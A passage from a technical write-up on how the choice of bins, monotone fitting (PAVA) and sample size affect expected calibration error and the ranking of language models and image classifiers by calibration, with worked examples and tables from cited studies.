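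The figures for Qwen3-30B raise a more serious doubt. It stated 100% for 55.8% of its answers, and the middle 90% of its stated numbers covered only 7.8 points of the scale. It must therefore have stated roughly 92% or more for about 95% of its answers, which puts its mean stated probability at 0.92 or higher. Its accuracy was 0.68, so its ECE should be at least 0.24 with any bins, but the published value is 0.17.

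These conflicts make the exact ECE values and the differences between binning rules unreliable. The clustering is more credible, because Xiong and colleagues also found that models mostly state values between 80% and 100%. A test with published answers and code is needed to measure the size of the effect on ECE.

### Words instead of numbers

Probability phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" produce even fewer distinct values. If a model chooses from seven phrases, its answers fall into at most seven groups, and the evaluator has to decide which number each phrase represents. That decision can affect the score more than the choice of bins. Suppose a model calls 200 of its 400 answers "likely" and 140 of them are right. This group adds nothing to the ECE if "likely" stands for 70%, but adds 0.05 if it stands for 80%.

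Evaluators who expect a single number may lose replies that give a phrase or a range. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the program that extracted stated probabilities accepted forms such as "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100". It excluded replies without a single clear number from the calibration score, so it would drop both "very likely" and "85–90". In a pilot experiment where Dai and Wang did not ask for a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a range or a non-whole number.

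## Whether the choice of bins changes the ranking of models

Changing the bins can reverse the ranking of two models, as it does for A and B, but only under certain conditions. Recalibrated image classifiers often meet those conditions, and studies of them have found many reversals. In the language-model comparisons below, the order mostly stayed the same when the bins changed, but only one of those comparisons is between different models.

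### When a reversal is possible

Let $P$ be the total surplus of true claims over all bins that have a surplus, and $Q$ the total deficit over all bins that have a deficit. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{P+Q}{N} = |\bar z - \bar p| + \frac{2\min(P,Q)}{N}.$$

The first term is the difference between accuracy and mean stated probability, which is the same for any bins. The choice of bins affects only the second term, which is zero unless the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Two models swap ranks only if a new binning rule changes their second terms by amounts that differ by more than the original gap between their scores.

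If a binning rule keeps equal stated probabilities together, the ECE must lie between $|\bar z - \bar p|$ and the ECE with distinct-value grouping. An evaluator can calculate both limits for each model, and if the ranges of two models don't overlap, no such rule can reverse their order. Model A's range runs from 0 to 0.08 and includes B's only possible score, 0.04, so a reversal is possible. If a model is overconfident at every value it states, its two limits are equal. No such rule can reverse the order of two models like this, even if their scores are close.

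RMS error is less stable because it also depends on how much the gaps vary. Suppose model A is overconfident by 0.02 on half its answers and by 0.14 on the other half, while model B is overconfident by 0.09 on all of them. If the two halves are in separate bins, A's RMS error is 0.10 and B's is 0.09, but if all answers are in one bin, A's falls to 0.08 and B's stays at 0.09. The ranking reverses even though both models are overconfident everywhere.

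When models are very overconfident, the choice of bins is unlikely to reverse their ranking. Merging bins then barely changes the RMS error, while the errors of many models on Humanity's Last Exam differ by several points or more.

Chance can also reverse a ranking when the difference between two models is smaller than the sampling bias. Suppose one model states 0.95 for 1,000 answers that each have a 92% chance of being right, and a second, perfectly calibrated model states 0.60 for 1,000 answers that each have a 60% chance. The table gives the expected ECE of each model if the evaluator splits the tied answers into equal-mass bins.

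| Bins | Answers per bin | Model stating 0.95 | Model stating 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.055 |

With ten or more bins, the perfectly calibrated model looks worse. Its observed frequencies vary more by chance, because $p(1-p)$ is larger at 0.60 than near 0.95. Distinct-value grouping would avoid this particular reversal by keeping each model's answers in one group.

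### Reversals among image classifiers

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, tested how the number of bins affects the ranking of recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities after training. They applied the methods to a single network trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked the results with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They calculated the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.59 for scores with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for scores with equal-width bins.

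The paper's formula for Spearman's correlation uses absolute differences in rank, whereas the standard formula uses squared differences. If the rankings covered the eight methods the paper lists, its formula could not give a value below 0.62, so it cannot have produced these averages. Nixon and colleagues probably calculated them with the standard formula.

They also published complete rankings of the eight methods under 32 versions of the calibration score. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, ranked first on ordinary ECE with equal-width bins. With equal-mass bins, it ranked fifth, and another method rose from seventh to third. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.31. Switching from absolute to squared gaps while keeping equal-width bins changes the order much less, with a correlation of 0.81.

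Recalibration had left little error to measure. Two versions of one method lowered the network's ECE from 0.024 to 0.007 and 0.013. When ECE is this low, small amounts of cancellation or sampling bias can change the ranking.

Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten models of the same architecture on each of three datasets. The rankings from different scores with equal-width bins had an average correlation of 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.29 on clothing pictures and 0.16 on handwritten digits. The scores differed in other ways, such as whether they used all the predicted probabilities or only the highest, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of bins.

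#### More bins favour accurate models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study, covering 180 image classifiers. In one family of related networks that differed in size and training, ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with the share of images misclassified. But the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had lower or higher ECE.

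The reason is that sampling bias depends on accuracy. For a bin with $n$ predictions, Minderer and colleagues show that chance raises the expected squared gap by

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(z) + \mathrm{Var}(p) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,p)\bigr),$$

where the variances and the covariance are taken within the bin. If every prediction in the bin is the same, only $\mathrm{Var}(z)/n$ remains. This is smaller for accurate models because their outcomes are nearly all 1s. Their probabilities also tend to follow the outcomes more closely, which increases the covariance and lowers the bias further. Adding bins therefore makes the less accurate models look worse.

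The bias can be as large as the differences between models. In one comparison, the larger of two networks had a classification error 0.08 lower than the smaller one's but an ECE 0.009 higher. Minderer and colleagues normally used 100 equal-mass bins and about 40,000 images. With those numbers, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of roughly 0.01.

They suggest comparing models on both accuracy and ECE. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is both more accurate and better calibrated. In their data, the set of Pareto-optimal models rarely changed with the version of ECE, even when the ranking by ECE alone changed.

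#### From 5 to 2,000 bins

Lu and colleagues tested a much wider range of bin counts on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. They saved many versions of each network during training, applied temperature scaling to each version and scored it on 5,000 test images. One set of results covers 40 training runs of a single network on different amounts of data, and another covers nine networks with five training runs each. The table gives the rank correlations between ECE values calculated with different numbers of equal-width bins.

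| Numbers of bins compared | Versions of one network | Versions of nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 5 and 2,000 | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| 20 and 2,000 | −0.01 | 0.67 |

For the single network, the ranking of its versions by ECE with 5 bins was partly the reverse of the ranking with 2,000. But 2,000 bins is an extreme choice for 5,000 images, since each bin holds only 2.5 images on average. Most of the measured calibration error is then due to chance, and this part of the error is larger for less accurate models. With 2,000 bins, the ranking by ECE was almost the same as the ranking by classification error, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.28 for 5 bins.

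Comparing 5 bins with 20 is closer to what evaluators of language models do. The correlation across the nine networks was 0.84, which means that many pairs of networks kept their order but some did not. Lu and colleagues also found that rankings were more stable with scores designed to reward honest probabilities.

The classifier results probably overstate the risk that the choice of bins changes the ranking of badly overconfident language models. Bins matter most when errors are small and go in both directions. Recalibration leaves a classifier with such errors by removing most of its general overconfidence or underconfidence, but evaluators usually score a language model's stated probabilities without recalibrating them. Lu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, when the models can be poorly calibrated.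 The classifier results are still a relevant warning for well-calibrated language models. Several leading models on Prophet Arena, for example, have ECEs within 0.002 of each other.

### Evidence from language models

#### Two models and three scales

Dai and Wang published a table of scores for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU under several binning rules. The table covers the usual scale from 0 to 100.

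| Binning rule | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.033 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.095 | 0.132 | 0.037 |
| 20 equal-width bins | 0.102 | 0.145 | 0.043 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.027 |

GPT-5.2 had the lower ECE under all four rules, and also with 10, 15 and 20 bins when the models used scales from 0 to 20 or 0 to 50. But a reader who took each model's score from a different paper could get the opposite result, because Llama 4 Maverick's equal-mass score of 0.078 is slightly better than GPT-5.2's 0.082 with ten equal-width bins.

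These two models are far enough apart that a reversal was unlikely. A harder test would compare Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout, which both averaged an ECE of 0.13 over three datasets. Their ECEs were equal on MMLU and TruthfulQA and differed by 0.01 on GSM8K. Dai and Wang's table of scores for different numbers of bins does not include them.

Dai and Wang were mainly interested in which scale gives the best-calibrated answers. For both models, the scale from 0 to 20 had the lowest ECE and the scale from 0 to 100 the highest, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. The size of the differences between scales varied more with the number of bins. For GPT-5.2, the ECE of the scale from 0 to 50 was lower than that of the usual scale by 0.004 with 10 bins and by 0.017 with 20.

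#### Three measures of confidence

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three ways to measure confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, rather than different models. For verbal confidence, each model chose one of five phrases, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted these to probabilities and recalibrated them. For internal confidence, a simple classifier used the model's activations from before the model answered. The third measure was the agreement among ten sampled answers. All three measures were available for 842 test questions.

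| Measure of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.1713 |
| Internal | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.1465 |

The ranking by ECE was the same with 15 and 10 equal-width bins. But with 10 bins, the difference in ECE between verbal and internal confidence fell from 0.0134 to 0.0012, mostly because internal confidence scored much better.

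Verbal and internal confidence may both be close to perfectly calibrated. With 842 answers and a Brier score near 0.15, a perfectly calibrated measure could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.034 with ten bins and 0.041 with 15. On a larger set of questions, which differed between the measures, the best and worst ECE were 0.007 apart (95% confidence interval −0.016 to 0.027). The ranking of verbal and internal confidence is therefore uncertain, even though it stayed the same when the bins changed.

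The choice of score mattered more than the number of bins. On the Brier score, agreement among answers ranked first and verbal confidence last, the exact reverse of the order on ECE. Verbal confidence had a low ECE partly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. It separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement among answers did, with about half the resolution.

#### Three sets of probabilities from one model

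In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested recalibration methods on Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability for each of several listed options. Laya calculates these probabilities directly instead of writing them as text. Khan and Misri divided the 1,065 synthetic test questions into four groups by question type and number of options, calculated the ECE within each group, and averaged the four values.

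| Probabilities | 5 equal-width bins | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.105 |

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the original probability rises. It came second under every binning rule, behind temperature scaling fitted separately to each group.

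However, although the order of the two methods was the same under all five binning rules, it depended on how the data were split. Khan and Misri divided the questions randomly into five parts, fitted each method on four and tested it on the fifth, so that no method was tested on the questions used to fit it. The scores in the table come from one random division. Over ten such divisions, isotonic regression had an average error of 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation across divisions, which was 0.007 for isotonic regression and 0.006 for temperature scaling.

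Combining the question groups also hid errors. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. When Khan and Misri scored all questions together, these errors partly cancelled, and the ECE was 0.073, compared with a group average of 0.143. Whether questions are scored together or by group can also change rankings. Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities with a fitted S-shaped curve, was slightly better than temperature scaling when all questions were scored together (0.036 against 0.039) but slightly worse on the group average (0.078 against 0.073).

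### Differences in accuracy

Accuracy affects the ranking with any choice of bins. If two overconfident models state about the same probabilities, the more accurate one has the lower ECE because its accuracy is closer to those probabilities.

An evaluator can reduce this effect by comparing the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the first always states a probability of 0.95 while the second always states 0.85. Both are right on 600 questions and both are wrong on 150. Only the first model is right on another 200, and only the second is right on the remaining 50.

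| Questions | Accuracy, model stating 0.95 | ECE | Accuracy, model stating 0.85 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 0.15 | 65% | 0.20 |
| The 750 with the same outcome | 80% | 0.15 | 80% | 0.05 |

The ranking of the two models reverses between the full set of questions and the 750. The choice of bins does not cause this, because each model states only one probability and its score is the same under any bins that keep equal probabilities together. On all the questions, the model stating 0.95 looks better calibrated because it is more accurate. On the 750 questions, the two models are equally accurate, and the model stating 0.85 looks better calibrated because its stated probability is closer to that accuracy.

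The comparison on all the questions is still the right one for a user who wants to know how far to trust each model's probabilities. A user of the less accurate model would see it state 85% for answers that are right only 65% of the time. The matched comparison tests how well the two models' probabilities fit the same outcomes, and it leaves out the 250 questions on which the models differed.

A change in grading can have a similar effect, because it changes the measured accuracy without changing the model's answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* compares stated probabilities with token probabilities for 20 combinations of five open models and four datasets. In 15 of these, the researchers also tried a stricter grading rule that required an exact match with a reference answer, and average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. When they measured the token probability of each answer after a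 bare question, the stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence by 0.181 on average. The change favoured the token probabilities every time, because these were mostly below the measured accuracy while the stated probabilities were above it.

### Prompts and other measurement choices

In the same study, the researchers also varied the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They kept each answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed. The table gives the average change in the difference between the two ECEs, relative to the bare question.

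| Choice changed | Average change in the ECE difference |
|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 |
| Grading rule (15 combinations) | 0.181 |
| How token probabilities are combined | 0.054 |
| Method of estimating ECE | 0.005 to 0.027 |

Replacing the bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. The researchers also replaced the usual ten-bin ECE with three methods that do not use fixed bins. Two caused no reversals, and the third caused one when the original prompt came before the answer.

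The ECE method had so little effect partly because the ECEs of stated and token probabilities were already far apart. With the bare question, they differed by 0.304 on average, so a change of 0.027 could rarely reverse their order. The study also compares two kinds of confidence within each model, and the text before the answer affected only the token probabilities. Its results therefore do not measure how much the prompt affects comparisons of stated probabilities between models.

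The prompt can change the calibration error of stated probabilities about as much as the bins did in Dai and Wang's test. GPT-3.5's calibration error rose by 0.063 when Tian and colleagues asked for the answer and the probability in separate turns instead of together. The largest effect of binning in Dai and Wang's scores above is the 0.067 difference between Llama 4 Maverick's scores with ten equal-mass bins and with 20 equal-width bins.

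The form of the question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models to state their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five phrases. The rank correlation between the numbers and the phrases was only 0.13. One likely reason is that about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare.

### How to test whether a ranking depends on the bins

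To isolate the effect of the bins, an evaluator should collect the answers once, score them under every binning rule, and keep everything else fixed. All models should answer the same questions with the same prompt, and the grading rule and the treatment of missing probabilities should not change.

The evaluator should fix the list of rules before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can choose rules that give a preferred ranking. The list could include 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, with edge values assigned to the upper bin in one version and the lower bin in another. It should also include equal-mass bins and distinct-value grouping. If an equal-mass rule splits tied answers between bins, the evaluator can average its scores over many random orders of those answers.

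Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, but it depends heavily on the number of models. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation is 0.98 in a ranking of eight models and 0.50 in a ranking of three. The evaluator should therefore also count the pairs that swap places and record how far apart their scores were. A swap between models scoring 0.041 and 0.042 matters much less than one between models scoring 0.04 and 0.08.

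#### Resampling the questions

Resampling can test whether a reversal is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates every model's score under every rule. All models and rules must use the same drawn questions (a paired draw). An unusually hard sample then affects all the models together, which usually makes the estimated differences between them more precise. Forecasting questions that depend on the same event should be drawn as a group, and so should repeated answers to the same question.

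*Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses 10,000 paired resamples and counts a reversal only if the 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero both before and after the change. All eight ECE reversals met this rule, as did eight of the 13 reversals on another score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The same rule would work for two models scored with different bins.

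Resampling raises the ECE because each new sample adds chance variation to the variation already present in the original answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average resampled score is about 40% higher than the typical original score. The intervals published by Khan and Misri fit this pattern. For temperature scaling, the measured error of 0.073 was close to the bottom of its interval, which ran from 0.068 to 0.127. Much of this bias cancels when the evaluator compares two models with similar accuracy and stated probabilities. If the models differ a lot, the bias can shift the interval for the difference in their ECE.

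As a further check, Khan and Misri simulated 300 sets of outcomes in which Laya's probabilities were exactly right, and calculated the ECE of each set. For the 681 questions with three to five options, 95% of the simulated scores were below 0.052, and the measured score was 0.054. For a group of only 25 questions, the 95% limit was 0.195, so the measured score of 0.154 could easily have come from chance. If two models both score below their simulated limits, their order provides little evidence about which is better calibrated.

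#### How many answers the test needs

A test with a few hundred answers can miss even a large reversal. The scores of models A and B differ by 0.04 with one bin and with two, but in opposite directions. With 400 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02 if the models' errors are independent. The difference is only about two standard errors with either number of bins, so the strict rule would miss the reversal more often than not. With 1,600 answers per model, the standard error would be about 0.01, and the test would usually detect the reversal.

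A larger sample also helps distinguish the two causes of reversals. A reversal caused by sampling bias should disappear as the number of answers grows, if the number of bins stays the same. When the bins combine errors in opposite directions, as they do for model A, the reversal remains however large the sample is.

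## Choosing bins by a rule: sample size, monotone fit and size limits

Several papers propose rules that set the bins from the sample size or the outcomes, so that the evaluator does not have to choose the number of bins by habit. These rules are meant mainly for outputs that vary continuously, and most need changes before they suit a language model that states only about twenty different probabilities.

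### The cube-root rule

With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel. With too many, chance raises the score. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an upper limit for each of these effects and looked for the number of bins that minimises the sum. For $N$ predictions in $B$ equal-width bins, the measured ECE differs from the true ECE on average by at most

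$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{N}}.$$

The first term bounds the error from grouping unequal predictions. Two predictions in the same bin differ by at most $1/B$. Futami and Fujisawa assume that the true frequency differs between two predictions by at most $L$ times the difference between those predictions, so it varies by at most $L/B$ within a bin. The second term bounds the error from chance, which grows as the bins get smaller.

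The sum is smallest at

$$B = \left(\frac{2(1+L)^2 N}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/3},$$

so the number of bins should grow as the cube root of the sample size. Eight times as many predictions call for twice as many bins. The same exponent holds for equal-mass bins. The analysis covers absolute gaps only, so it does not apply to the RMS error.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, had already reached this exponent for equal-mass bins by a shorter argument. The variance of the observed frequencies is proportional to $B/N$, and the squared error from bin width is proportional to $1/B^2$. As $N$ grows, the two shrink at the same rate when $B$ is proportional to $N^{1/3}$.

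The rule gives an exponent but no definite number of bins, because nobody knows $L$ in advance. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa simply rounded $N^{1/3}$ down. Minimising their formula with $L = 1$ gives more than twice as many bins:

| Test | Predictions | $N^{1/3}$, rounded down | Formula with $L = 1$ | Bins in the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench | 300 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
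| Models A and B | 400 | 7 | 17 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 13 | 31 | 25 |
| Prophet Arena | 72,136 | 41 | 94 | 10 |

This difference reverses the ranking of models A and B. With seven equal-width bins, 0.90 and 0.95 both fall in the top bin, which starts at 0.857, so A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.04. With 17 bins, an edge at 0.941 separates the two values, and A's ECE rises to 0.08.

The guarantee is also loose. With 2,500 predictions and 31 bins, the formula allows the measured ECE to be wrong by 0.20, far more than the differences evaluators usually want to detect. The best number of bins also depends on how well calibrated the model is. A single bin is best for a perfectly calibrated model, because it has the least sampling bias and there are no calibration errors for it to average out.

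#### Why the rule fits stated probabilities poorly

The derivation assumes that predictions have a continuous distribution, so no value occurs more than once and narrower bins always reduce the first kind of error. But if a model states only 20 different probabilities, that error disappears once each one has its own bin, and more bins can only add noise. The best number of bins therefore stops growing at 20, however many answers the evaluator collects.

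With 1,000 answers, the simple version of the rule gives ten bins. Equal-mass bins may then split a frequently stated value, and equal-width bins may combine it with others, for reasons unrelated to the trade-off the rule is meant to balance.

Frequencies are also easier to estimate when forecasts take only a few values. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the typical error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size, compared with the cube root for continuous forecasts. Eight times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8 for forecasts with few values and 2 for continuous ones.

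### Adding bins until the frequencies fall

Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the outcomes. Their method, the monotone sweep, begins with two equal-mass bins and checks that the observed frequency in the upper bin is at least as high as in the lower one. It then tries three bins, four and so on, and stops as soon as the frequency falls from any bin to the next. The score uses the last number of bins that passed, or one bin if two fail.

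The method assumes that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues support this with a result from signal detection theory that, with unlimited data, a model trained by maximum likelihood should be more accurate on cases where it is more confident. They conclude that a fall in measured accuracy is probably an artefact of small samples and that the bins are too narrow.

In their simulations of image classifiers, the sweep had the lowest bias of seven methods overall. It also identified the best of three recalibration methods for seven of ten networks, compared with three for the usual score with 15 equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues judged which method was best by estimating the true calibration error from curves fitted to the data. The sweep did less well for perfectly calibrated models, where the best number of bins was four or fewer and the sweep usually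 used too many.

The maximum-likelihood argument does not carry over easily to stated probabilities. Training directly adjusts a classifier's confidence to match the correct labels, but ordinary training on text does not fit a language model's written "95%" to the model's own accuracy. Events may therefore really happen less often as the stated probability rises. On KalshiBench, events in GPT-5.2's top bin happened less often than those in its other bins, which helped show how the model had interpreted the prompt.

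Model A has a real fall in frequency as the stated probability rises, from 0.98 in the lower of its two equal-mass bins to 0.87 in the upper. The sweep therefore goes back to a single bin, and A's score is zero. Model B's frequencies rise from 0.86 to 0.91, so the sweep keeps at least two bins and B scores about 0.04.

The sweep can also be unstable when stated probabilities have little relation to accuracy. Suppose a model spreads its stated probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and is right 20% of the time at every level. When the sweep tries two bins, chance alone determines which has the higher frequency of correct answers, so in about half of all samples it stops at one bin. The RMS error is then about 0.30, compared with about 0.39 for two bins and a true value of 0.42.

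#### The sweep on language models

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used the sweep for all their calibration scores on 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They took confidence from token probabilities rather than stated numbers, so their data were continuous, as the method requires. On about 420 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure of confidence. This is a lenient test because they tried many measures on each model.

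Moore and colleagues also concluded that the models tended to be better calibrated than people who had answered the same questions, for whom they calculated errors of 0.21 and 0.23 on the multiple-choice version. But for people, they compared confidence with accuracy on each question and averaged the absolute differences. For the models, they first pooled questions into bins, which lets errors on different questions cancel. Pooling the human data in the same way could have lowered the human errors but not raised them, so the comparison favours the models.

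### Optimal bins and the monotone constraint

Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, defined what it would mean for a set of bins to be optimal. Each bin's observed frequency serves as an estimate for every answer in the bin, and good bins make these estimates fit the outcomes closely. With squared error, the criterion is to minimise

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}(z_i - \bar z_b)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar z_1 \le \bar z_2 \le \dots \le \bar z_B.$$

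Without the monotone constraint, giving every answer its own bin would reduce the total error to zero, because each bin's frequency would equal its single outcome, 0 or 1. The constraint almost always rules out this useless solution, because outcomes sorted by stated probability almost always fall from 1 to 0 somewhere.

Since the outcomes are 0 or 1, the error within a bin equals $\bar z_b(1-\bar z_b)$. The weighted total is the uncertainty term of the Brier score minus the resolution term, so minimising it makes the bins differ as much as possible in how often their claims are true. The stated probabilities affect the bins only by setting the order of the answers. If a model halved every probability it stated, the optimal bins would contain the same answers, even though its calibration could change a lot.

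#### The algorithm step by step

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAVA) finds the optimal bins. Matsubara and colleagues credit this observation to Dimitriadis and colleagues, who used PAVA to choose the bins of reliability diagrams. They add a proof that PAVA minimises their own criterion.

Suppose a model states five different probabilities for 400 answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Frequency after PAVA |
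|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

PAVA starts with the lowest stated probability and works upwards. The frequency rises from 0.60 to 0.86, so the first two groups stay separate. It then falls to 0.70 at a stated probability of 0.85, so PAVA merges that group with the one below it. The merged group has 121 right answers out of 150, a frequency of 0.807. A merge can lower a group's frequency below that of the group beneath it, so PAVA compares the two again. Here 0.807 is still above 0.60, so they stay separate.

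The next group, at 0.90, has a frequency of 0.74. This is below 0.807, so PAVA merges again, which gives 195 right answers out of 250, or 0.78. The last group has a higher frequency, 0.91, so it stays separate. The result is three groups, with frequencies of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.91.

The merges also lower the ECE, from 0.096 with one group for each stated value to 0.066 with the three merged groups. The score falls because the model's underconfidence at 0.80 now offsets part of its overconfidence at 0.85 and 0.90.

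The evaluator should combine equal stated probabilities before running PAVA, as in the table, because the result can otherwise depend on the order of answers in the file. If a model states 0.90 for 1,000 answers and the file lists the 100 wrong ones first, PAVA keeps a block with frequency 0 separate from a block with frequency 1. Scoring those blocks gives an ECE of 0.18, even though the answers are perfectly calibrated.

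#### Why forecasters adopted it

PAVA doesn't require evaluators to choose the number of bins or their edges, so two evaluators with the same data get the same diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. One forecasting method's reliability diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. PAVA gave a single diagram without the sharp spikes that sparse bins had caused.

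In simulations where the true frequency rose with the forecast, PAVA also estimated the frequencies more accurately than fixed bins or equal-mass bins at every sample size tested, whether the forecasts were continuous or had 10 or 50 distinct values. But the simulated forecasters were all perfectly calibrated, so none of these tests included a case like model A, whose true frequencies fall.

### Models A and B after a monotone fit

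Model A's frequency falls from 0.98 to 0.87, so PAVA merges its two groups and A's ECE becomes zero. PAVA leaves model B's groups separate, and B's ECE stays at 0.04. A therefore scores better than B with the optimal bins, but worse with distinct-value grouping.

The fall in A's frequencies is unlikely to be chance. If A were equally accurate at both values, the difference between two groups of 200 would have a standard error of about 0.026. The observed difference is 0.11, more than four standard errors, and a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 3 of 100,000 samples of independent answers. The constraint therefore removes a real feature of the model in this case.

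#### A Brier decomposition based on PAVA

Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration in a different way, which keeps most of this information. They use PAVA to recalibrate the forecasts, replacing each stated probability with the frequency of its merged group, and then check how much the Brier score improves. Write $S$ for the original Brier score, $S_C$ for the score after recalibration and $S_R$ for the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency. Then

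$$S = \underbrace{(S - S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_R - S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The equation holds exactly, even for continuous forecasts, without the within-bin terms of Stephenson and colleagues. Miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. If the observed frequencies already rise with the stated values, the three parts equal the reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms computed with one bin for each distinct stated value.

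The European weather centre's rain forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Their miscalibration was 0.066 and their discrimination 0.044. A statistically corrected version scored 0.232, with lower miscalibration (0.018) but also lower discrimination (0.030). The uncorrected forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better, but their total score was worse because their probabilities were badly calibrated.

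For the two invented models, the parts are:

| Model | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0728 | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.0694 |
| B | 0.1028 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.1018 |

B again has the lower miscalibration. PAVA gives all of A's answers the same recalibrated probability, 0.925, but the score still compares this with the probability A stated for each answer. A stated 0.95 for the answers that were right less often and 0.90 for those that were right more often, so replacing both with 0.925 improves its Brier score by 0.0034. The ECE misses this error because it averages the stated probabilities within the merged group first.

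The monotone fit still understates A's miscalibration. With one group for each value, A's reliability term is 0.0064, which is 0.0030 higher than with the monotone fit. The difference is the further improvement a user could get by trusting A's 0.90s more than its 0.95s, which a monotone recalibration cannot do.

The difference of 0.0018 in miscalibration between the two models is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.0014 given 400 independent answers each. The decomposition avoids the misleading zero for A, but 400 answers per model are too few to establish from it which model is better calibrated.

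### Limits on the size of each bin

PAVA can produce very large and very small bins because its criterion includes only the total error. Matsubara and colleagues therefore added a minimum and a maximum number of predictions per bin and called the new version PAVA-BC, for "block constraints".

PAVA-BC also works upwards through the sorted predictions. It merges two neighbouring blocks without checking their frequencies if together they hold no more than the minimum number of predictions. If they hold more, it merges them only when the frequency does not rise from the lower block to the higher one and the combined block stays within the maximum. It sets aside enough predictions at the top of the list to make one bin of the minimum size. It adds these to the last block unless the combined block would exceed the maximum, in which case it keeps them as a separate bin.

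The default minimum and maximum bin sizes for $N$ predictions are $N/20$ and $N/5$, which give between 5 and 20 bins. Since the maximum can prevent a merge that PAVA would make, the frequencies sometimes fall from one bin to the next. Matsubara and colleagues accept these mild violations of monotonicity to get better bin sizes.

They measured the trade-off for two random forests, a common type of classifier. One classified satellite images and the other used data on insurance customers. The total error weights each bin by its size, as in the criterion above, while the average within-bin error weights all bins equally.

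| Bins | Satellite images: total error | Average within-bin error | Insurance customers: total error | Average within-bin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAVA | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.0509 | 0.0834 |
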